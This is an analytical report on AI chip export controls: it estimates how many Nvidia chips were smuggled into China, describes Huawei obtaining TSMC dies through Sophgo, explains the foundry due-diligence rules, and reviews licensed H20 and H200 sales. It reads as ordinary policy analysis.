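Super Micro and Megaspeed make up nearly 90% of the total, and both figures are uncertain. The Super Micro figure assumes that $2.5 billion bought 80,000 chips, at about $31,000 each including a share of the server's cost. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000 to $500,000, the same money would have bought only 40,000 to 67,000 chips. But the assumption is reasonable, because Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 per chip. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips that Nvidia could not find in its 2025 audit, but Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of them.

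### From alleged cases to a total

The simplest way to estimate the total is to adjust the reported cases for inaccurate allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that the allegations are about 80% accurate, which reduces the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 226,000. It also assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, so it multiplies by four to reach a total of about 900,000.

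The model's median for this half is only 530,000, mainly because it also allows for chips in each case that never reached China. Its range for Super Micro is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reaching China, and its range for Megaspeed is zero to all 50,000 of the missing chips. Using the midpoints of both ranges lowers the starting figure from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same two steps then give about 610,000. Further discounts on individual cases probably explain most of the remaining difference.

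The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, meaning that it draws a random value for each uncertain quantity many times over and reports the spread of the results. The detection rate contributes most of the spread on the diversion side. This table changes the detection rate and keeps everything else the same:

| Share detected | Simple calculation | Model's median, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
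| 25% | 900,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 170,000 |

The table has a row for 60% because Epoch AI gives two versions of the range. The main text has a 90% interval of 10–80% with a median of 25%, but a note has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The note is probably closer to what the model uses. Simulations like this often use a distribution whose median is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 24.5% for 10–60% and 28% for 10–80%. The choice between the two ranges matters mainly for the low end of the estimate.

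There is little direct evidence for any of these rates. Epoch AI relies on research into other crimes, which estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. But the research concerns very different offenders, and large schemes are easier to notice than small ones. If investigators have already found the biggest smuggler, they may have found far more than a quarter of the chips while missing most of the smugglers. Multiplying the Super Micro case by four assumes that undetected smugglers moved three times as many chips as that scheme allegedly did.

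### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

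For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips for the year.

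Multiplying the lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million, though such extremes are unlikely to occur together. The number of sellers is even less certain for 2025, because journalists published fewer counts. The model also allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked the H20. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips during those months, including almost $400 million sold by one seller, Gate of the Era.

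Over both years, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI's average of the two estimates is 660,000, which is closer to the resale figure even though diversion gets more weight. This is because the model averages the results of each simulation rather than the two medians, so occasional very high results raise the median of the averages. For example, if a simulation produces 500,000 for one estimate and 2 million for the other, their equally weighted average is 1.25 million.

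Some cases appear in both halves of the estimate, and the chips on sale in mid-2025 may have included some from the Super Micro servers in the indictment. The agreement between the two halves is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI also writes that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000, but its range implies a slightly more than 5% chance that the total is lower.

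### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when BIS blocked sales of the nearly full-strength chips that Nvidia had been selling to China legally. Gregory Allen found no public evidence of it before then, according to his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. One known order from that period was for 2,400 H100s at a total price of $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the eight networks had handled at least 16,000 chips.

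CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model includes two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy much larger quantities from server makers and send some of the chips to China.

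The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and sellers can list chips they do not yet have, but the listings leave out chips already sold.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on China and technology, takes the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds its own simulation for 2025. The table shows the medians in H100-equivalents:

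| | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | 452,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100-equivalent. But about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, so by Epoch AI's conversion the 2024 figure should be about 103,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, the two totals differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were from the new Blackwell generation. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after model on the black market, which supports that assumption.

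All three ranges overlap, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on the CNAS model and use much of the same reporting. The estimates are also very sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public, and that one case raised it by 30%.

ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so some of these chips may be less useful than their specifications suggest. But Chinese engineers may have learned to do the repairs themselves.

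### Missing exports from Malaysia

Customs records provide a check independent of prosecutors and journalists. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote the April estimate, but these data are new.

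Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well, because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have much less reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and two seizures show how smugglers try to avoid them. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officials seized 72 servers there in June 2026 that had been declared as "computer components". The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) adds that the servers had passed through the airport's free commercial zone without permits. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials stopped another shipment in October, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components. About 260 shipments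 of that size would account for the gap, or one every three days for two years.

Part of the gap also has innocent explanations. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. China can therefore record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new plant in Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks a month and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also has a large factory there. Customs categories for servers also include ordinary machines that China can buy freely.

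If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's case list. That is a fifth to a quarter of the April median, from Malaysia alone. This is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand, but also with a total near the bottom of the range if Malaysia is the main route. Many of these servers may already be in the case list, so this estimate cannot be added to the list's total.

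### Purchase and shipping records

C4ADS searched Chinese government purchasing records for contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Suppliers often included the chips in large orders for many products, which makes them hard to spot. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

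At $30,000 per chip, the two sets of records together account for about 500 chips, less than 0.1% of the April median. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents. Public institutions have to publish many of their purchases, but Alibaba and DeepSeek do not, and a search for "H100" will not find servers that smugglers have relabeled as tea.

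The records are better evidence of who gets the chips than of how many they get. Most of the institutions in the contracts have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a similar purchase as recently as October 2026. Even a few dozen chips could help weapons research, though they would make no difference to a lab training a leading model.

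### Figures published since April 2026

The largest new figure comes from The Information, which reported in November 2026 that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, had helped move 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*. The claim reportedly comes from two people who know her. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) more cautiously reports that Chinese companies received some of the chips directly and rented others in foreign data centres, and that nobody has established how many entered China. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

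Some of these 240,000 chips are probably among the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported, because its Malaysian subsidiary was part of the alleged network. Nvidia's auditors found 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips outside China, so if the 240,000 include all of Megaspeed's imports, at most 154,000 could have been in China at the time. The April case list already includes 50,000 of those 154,000, which leaves at most 104,000 to add. If there is no overlap with Megaspeed or any other known case, and every chip entered China, all 240,000 would be new.

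Adding either number to 660,000 would be a mistake, because the April estimate already allows for undetected smuggling. A new case mostly moves chips from the undetected part of the estimate to the detected part, so it does more to rule out low totals than to raise the median. If the alleged cases don't overlap, they would total about 520,000 H100-equivalents, far above the bottom of the April range. However, some of those chips may have moved in 2026, after the period the estimate covers.

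Companies tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million of AI servers in China, according to i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026). At Super Micro prices, that would be about 9,000 chips. They are probably part of the 240,000, but this smaller figure is better evidence of where the hardware is. Grunewald writes that Chinese financing filings also show restricted Nvidia servers that Moonshot AI allegedly rents inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

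The case against Greg Lui is more clearly new, since the April list has no case under his name. The $300 million worth of servers in the charges would hold about 12,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The arrest came long after the alleged shipments, so more cases about shipments from 2024 and 2025 will probably follow.

### What would narrow the range

Better information about the two biggest cases would make the estimate much more precise. In the simple calculation, the total is about 225,000 H100-equivalents higher if $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China rather than $1.25 billion, and about 355,000 higher if Megaspeed's 50,000 chips went there. Liaw's trial in March 2027 may produce evidence about the Super Micro servers, and serial numbers from the count that Megaspeed has commissioned could largely settle whether its chips went to China.

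The detection rate would still be a guess, but investigators could measure it. They could buy or photograph a sample of restricted chips on sale in China, read the serial numbers, and ask Nvidia and the server makers to identify the first buyers. If 50 of 200 chips came from known schemes, the detection rate would be about 25%, plus or minus six percentage points. That would narrow the diversion estimate from 180,000–1.6 million chips to perhaps 400,000–700,000, if the case figures were right. The sample would have to cover more than the online marketplaces, since large buyers may never use them.

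CNAS recommends collecting the data routinely instead. BIS could require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or transferred to a new owner, and could make owners outside the United States prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Researchers could meanwhile repeat the Malaysian comparison for Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore.

Even faked serial numbers can be useful evidence. Allen cites a report that smugglers who expected an inspection copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines. If an inspector records one of these numbers in Malaysia and investigators later find it on a server in Shenzhen, they have identified both a smuggled server and the company that covered for it.

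## Chips made for Huawei at TSMC through another company

The smuggling estimates cover finished chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's. They leave out the millions of processor dies that Huawei seems to have obtained from TSMC for its own Ascend AI chips. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC years earlier, but another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered a chip with the same design as Huawei's, and TSMC made it.

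### How the match came to light

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut off its access to TSMC's factories the following year. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, according to TelecomLead. But in October 2024, news emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (TrendForce, 2024) summarises a Reuters report that Sophgo had ordered an identical chip. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the US government, Chinascope reports.

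Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, and was not on the Entity List when it placed the order. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. The match is strong evidence that the two companies' chips share a design, but it does not show how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei or who at Sophgo knew. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

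Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched the design and probably ended up with Huawei, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). CSIS, citing government sources, put the number at more than two million. A 910B uses one such die and does roughly a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million dies could provide nearly 1 million H100-equivalents, and two million could provide about 650,000. Even the lower figure is about equal to Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

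Huawei had probably not used all the dies by then. Epoch AI's combined total for legal imports and Chinese production is only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Some dies fail during packaging, and Huawei is short of memory for the rest.

### The investigation of TSMC

In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips that could be used for AI and were made with 7-nanometre or newer processes, Claims Journal reports. The department also investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, two unnamed sources told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. One of them based this figure on the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions, according to Taiwan News.

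A maximum penalty of $1 billion implies sales of $500 million, since the penalty can be up to twice the value of the sales. That is about $170 per die if TSMC made three million. TSMC's 2024 revenue was about $90 billion, so it had little to gain from breaking the rules. It also had a lot to lose, including $6.6 billion in US government money for its factories in Arizona. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei* said it would be surprising if TSMC had knowingly supplied Huawei.

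TSMC could face a civil penalty even if it didn't know the chips were for Huawei. The 910B has a TPP of roughly 5,000, just above the main threshold of 4,800. If Sophgo's version was as fast, TSMC would have needed a licence to send it to any company in China, at least under the thresholds in force since November 2023.

Past settlements suggest a fine well below the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives for Huawei, or about 27% of their value. Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed to pay half the value of its sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). At those rates, TSMC would pay $135–250 million on sales of $500 million.

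When the possible fine became public, it was unclear how or when the matter would be resolved (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). Neither the Commerce Department nor TSMC appears to have announced an outcome since. Under the usual five-year limit on federal civil penalties, BIS would have until 2029 to act on sales made in 2024.

### Why a foundry may not know whom a design is for

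A customer sends a foundry a design file that describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The file does not have to name the product or its final buyer. The foundry would find it difficult to work out the chip's performance from this file, even if the contract allowed it to try. Sophgo was also a plausible customer for a large AI chip, because it designed its own AI chips.

The foundry may not see the finished product either, because many customers take their dies to an outside packaging company, which can put several in one package and add memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a customer who orders a die just below the red-flag count of 50 billion transistors and has another company build it into a package that exceeds the control thresholds. That red flag also required high-bandwidth memory, so a foundry selling bare dies might never have had reason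 to raise it.

TSMC had made the first Ascend 910 before Huawei lost access, so it could in principle have compared new orders with Huawei's earlier designs. This would have revealed a copied or lightly altered design, but not an entirely new one.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

BIS's answer was the foundry rule of January 2025, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, the law presumes that it belongs in 3A090.a, the class of the most powerful AI chips, and that it is meant for data centres. The exporter then has to follow the licensing rules for that class unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

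1. **A trusted designer.** The designer is either "approved" or "authorised". BIS initially approved 33 companies by name, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. A designer could be authorised without individual vetting if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the listed partner countries, had no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agreed to supply information for the foundry's reports to BIS.
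2. **A count by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **A count by an approved packaging company.** One of 24 companies on a BIS list packages the chip and attests to the same limit.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Under the rule, a foundry can calculate the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. It doesn't have to count the actual transistors or understand the design.

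Suppose a Singaporean company designs a 200-square-millimetre chip for network equipment, to be made with a 7-nanometre process that fits about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. The chip would have about 18 billion transistors, so under the original rule it would pass if TSMC packaged it. Two of these dies in one package would have 36 billion transistors and fail. A single 650-square-millimetre AI die would also fail, with 59 billion. Even the small chip would fail if it was packaged by a company that was not on the list, because nobody BIS trusted would have checked the finished package.

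A chip that overcomes the presumption is still subject to the controls. If Nvidia designs a chip that exceeds the thresholds, the chip needs a licence for China, but the foundry can rely on Nvidia's classification.

Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report on their authorised designers, giving each designer's contact details, the products and the quantities sold. They attach a vetting form that covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the deal is on a US screening list, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying. Any unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. The reports are due a month after each quarter ends, so a proxy could receive up to four months of chips before its name reached BIS.

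### The April 2026 extension

BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval to keep it, and it would have run out 180 days after they applied. Less than a week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to the end of the year. BIS said this would give designers more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications. A designer that applies on 31 December can stay authorised until late June 2027 and will need a decision by then.

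BIS expected the extension to lead to about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. It estimated that the 75 requests would take 38 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour each. That looks low, since an applicant has to describe its ownership and record-keeping and certify that it will follow the rules, and officials may want to visit it.

### The November 2026 tightening

A chip could stay under the transistor limit and still be covered by 3A090.a. Nvidia's H100 uses a process that fits roughly 140 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die of about 214 square millimetres would reach the 30 billion limit. A chip just under that size, with the same performance per square millimetre as the H100, would have a performance density of about 19 and a TPP of about 4,100, well above the 1,600 at which 3A090.a starts for chips with that performance density. The foundry could still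 have attested truthfully to the transistor count and relied on the customer's false statement about performance.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the transistor-count options away from designers in destinations where AI chips can be sent only with a licence, according to the summary in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent also matters, so a Chinese company cannot keep the options by designing its chips through a subsidiary in, say, Japan. The same rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the licensing list, so designers there lose the options as well. The changes took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

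The table shows which orders can overcome the presumption. The transistor counts are for the finished package.

| Order | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese authorised designer, 59 billion | Yes | Yes, while its status lasts |
| Singaporean designer, 18 billion, packaged by TSMC | Yes | No, unless BIS approves the designer |
| Singaporean designer, 36 billion, packaged by TSMC | No | No, unless BIS approves the designer |
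| Chinese-owned designer, 18 billion, packaged by TSMC | Yes | No |
| Chinese-owned designer, 59 billion | No | No |

The purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each fall below the limit, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. It is unclear whether anyone had done this.

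### Costs for ordinary designers

The January 2025 rule placed a fairly light burden on most designers. BIS wrote that Taiwan and the listed partner countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and designers there could continue as before if they supplied the information for the reports. The rule also became weaker than BIS had planned, because it was meant to work alongside the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing. After that, a chip that failed the test still needed a licence for China, but generally not for a country such as Malaysia.

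The November change burdens ordinary designers much more. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count options, 이 reports, and the six South Korean companies among the 24 approved packaging companies may also lose orders. The change most affects Chinese-owned designers of phone, car and network chips. They cannot become approved or authorised, so they now appear to need a licence to bring home even a small chip made with a modern process at TSMC or Samsung. Some will turn to SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC would gain business, but the new orders would compete with Huawei's for its limited advanced capacity.

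BIS could have closed much of the gap with less burden by lowering the limit to 10 billion transistors. By the same arithmetic, a chip below that limit would have a TPP under 1,600 even if it were as efficient as the H100. The lower limit would have caught the small AI dies while letting many ordinary chips through. But a customer could still buy many small chips and connect them outside the package, though this is slower and uses more power.

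### Whether proxy orders continued

There is no good public evidence that Huawei obtained new dies from TSMC through proxies in 2025 or 2026. Researchers found TSMC dies in the later Ascend 910C, but TSMC says they match dies it made before it stopped shipping, according to a report posted on the forum SemiWiki. A stockpile of two or three million dies makes this plausible. Memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the same chips also seems to predate the December 2024 restrictions.

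But TSMC has an obvious interest in that explanation. The old stock could also make new purchases hard to detect, because a new die made to the same design would look much like an old one. A TSMC die in an Ascend chip designed after 2024 would be far clearer evidence of a new proxy.

The Sophgo order would now be difficult to repeat, because TSMC would have to presume that a large die for a Chinese company was a controlled AI chip. A proxy in Taiwan or a partner country, with no declared Chinese parent, would have a better chance. Until the end of 2026, it could qualify as an authorised designer without BIS vetting it first, so it would have to deceive only the foundry. After that, it would also have to apply for approval and persuade government officials.

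## Permitted sales to China: the H20 and the H200

Huawei apparently got its TSMC dies through a proxy, but many foreign AI chips reached China with the US government's knowledge and permission. Nvidia designed some of them to fall just below the control thresholds. The Trump administration has also approved sales of the H200, which far exceeds those thresholds. The government has reversed its policy on these sales more than once since April 2025, without a vote in Congress and mostly without publishing a rule.

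### A chip designed to fit the rules

The TPP and performance density limits that BIS adopted in October 2023 ruled out the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had been selling in China. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Its performance density is 2.9 because it uses the same large die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled. A chip with that density is controlled if its TPP is 2,400 or more, and a chip with that TPP is controlled if its density is 3.2 or more. The H20 was 1.3% below the TPP limit and 9% below the density limit.

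The rules did not limit memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. This makes the H20 good for inference, the work of running a finished model, though it is poor for training AI models. To generate each word of an answer, a chip must read all the model's weights. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 50 times a second and an H200 60 times, so the two chips generate answers for a single user at similar speeds. Training requires far more arithmetic for each weight read, so an H200 can be more than six times as fast.

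### The H20 ban and its reversal

Chinese companies reportedly ordered about $18 billion of H20s in the first months of 2025. On 9 April, US officials told Nvidia that the chip now needed an export licence, citing the speed of its memory and links. BIS can impose such a requirement on one company by letter, without changing its published rules. Nvidia had delivered $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it could no longer use.

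In July, the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China, an arrangement that BIS never wrote into its regulations.

By then Beijing had turned against the H20. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied building. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. They were reportedly offended by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark that the plan was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

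### The conditions for selling an H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. The chip still needs a licence, but officials no longer start from a presumption of denial if the exporter meets these conditions:

1. **Performance.** The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
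2. **American supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity needed for chips of the same or a newer generation for US users.
3. **Volume.** The computing power of all the chips of that model sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States since the model's launch.
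4. **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from every shipment there before export.
5. **Customer checks.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describes the buyer's security and customer screening, and lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s.

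The volume cap is looser than it sounds. If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American users, it may send 500,000 to China. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is more than half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The cap is based on total sales since launch, so it never falls as the chip ages, though it will stop rising once Americans buy only newer models.

The supply condition is stricter as written. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that John Molenaar, chair of the House committee on China, warned the Commerce Department that the worldwide memory shortage might make the condition hard to meet. Officials had nevertheless approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May.

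The laboratory test is the easiest condition to verify, but it shows only what a chip can do. BIS relies on the Chinese buyer to say who will use the chip, and American inspectors can visit a data centre in China only with Beijing's cooperation.

### The 25% payment

Trump announced that the government would take 25% of the sales, but the January rule does not mention a payment. The government collects the money through an import tariff instead. The new licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they can go to China. A 25% tariff took effect on the same day as the rule. It applies to chips in two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one of which fits the H200 and the other AMD's MI325X. The tariff exempts almost every domestic use, and Pillsbury concludes that in practice it seems to fall on chips bound for China.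 Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the president's order forbids refunds on these chips.

The Constitution probably explains this detour. It provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The 15% deal on the H20 was open to both objections. A tariff on imports avoids them in form, but a challenger could argue that a tariff paid almost entirely on goods passing through on their way abroad is in effect an export tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court disregarded the label on a port charge and struck it down for exporters because the amount did not match the services they received. The government could answer that the chips do enter the country and that Congress has let the president tax imports for national security reasons.

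No court appears to have ruled on the H200 tariff. Nvidia has the clearest grounds to sue but little reason to, because the payment was one of the conditions for permission to sell. The arrangement gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it restricts for security reasons.

### How the H200 compares

The table uses rounded figures from manufacturers' published specifications and counts only dense calculations. Rubin is Nvidia's chip generation after Blackwell, and the company announced in November 2026 that its first Rubin systems had shipped.

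| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 1.3 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 8.9 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 |

Supporters of the sales point out that the H200 is two generations old and does about a ninth as much arithmetic as a Rubin. Critics compare it with the chips China can make. The H200 does twice as much arithmetic as Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, and a third more than the older 910C, which joins two dies in one package. The comparison with Chinese chips matters more for judging how much a sale adds to China's computing power.

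### How many H200s have reached China

Grunewald estimated on 11 November 2026 that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. Their combined computing power equals about 3% of what Epoch AI estimates China had legally imported or produced domestically by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer, the first sizeable deliveries. Several other internet companies have since obtained similar numbers.

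Six days after Grunewald published the estimate, Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Grunewald's figure may therefore be too low, but many of the chips Nvidia sold may not have entered the mainland.

About 600,000 H200s are stockpiled in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that arrived there lawfully already have US permission.

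The Chinese government is the main obstacle to these sales. The US allows each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but China's state planning agency has to approve each purchase and wants companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. Hong Kong is a poor place to run them because they use so much power. At the power figures used earlier for Super Micro's servers, 600,000 H200s would need about 1.1 gigawatts with cooling, roughly a tenth of the city's peak electricity demand. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference.

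Nvidia has also stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access on 16 November. Huang has since returned as chief executive, but Nvidia has not announced any new shipments.

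### The case for selling, and what happened

Huang has long argued that the United States should compete for the Chinese market, and told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving it up was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Supporters of the sales expect them to bring in revenue for American companies, keep China dependent on American technology, and reduce smuggling.

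**Revenue.** So far the sales have mattered little to Nvidia. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter, and total revenue had doubled in a year. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong at $30,000 each, the $18 billion would still have been less than a fifth of that quarter's revenue. The inventory also shows the risk of building chips for a market that either government can close.

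The argument that chip sales keep China dependent on Nvidia rests mostly on the company's CUDA software. Chinese developers have to rewrite and retest their CUDA programs to use Huawei's chips, so each year on Nvidia hardware adds to the work of switching. Nvidia's sales also leave Huawei with less money to improve its own products, and the more China depends on Nvidia, the more it would lose if Washington later cut off supply.

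Recent orders are good evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards weak enough to export legally, worth over $35 billion at list prices. If each card has about the same TPP as an H20, the orders add up to 450,000 H100-equivalents, over ten times Grunewald's estimate for the H200. Nobody has reported that the cards have arrived, and Beijing could block them too.

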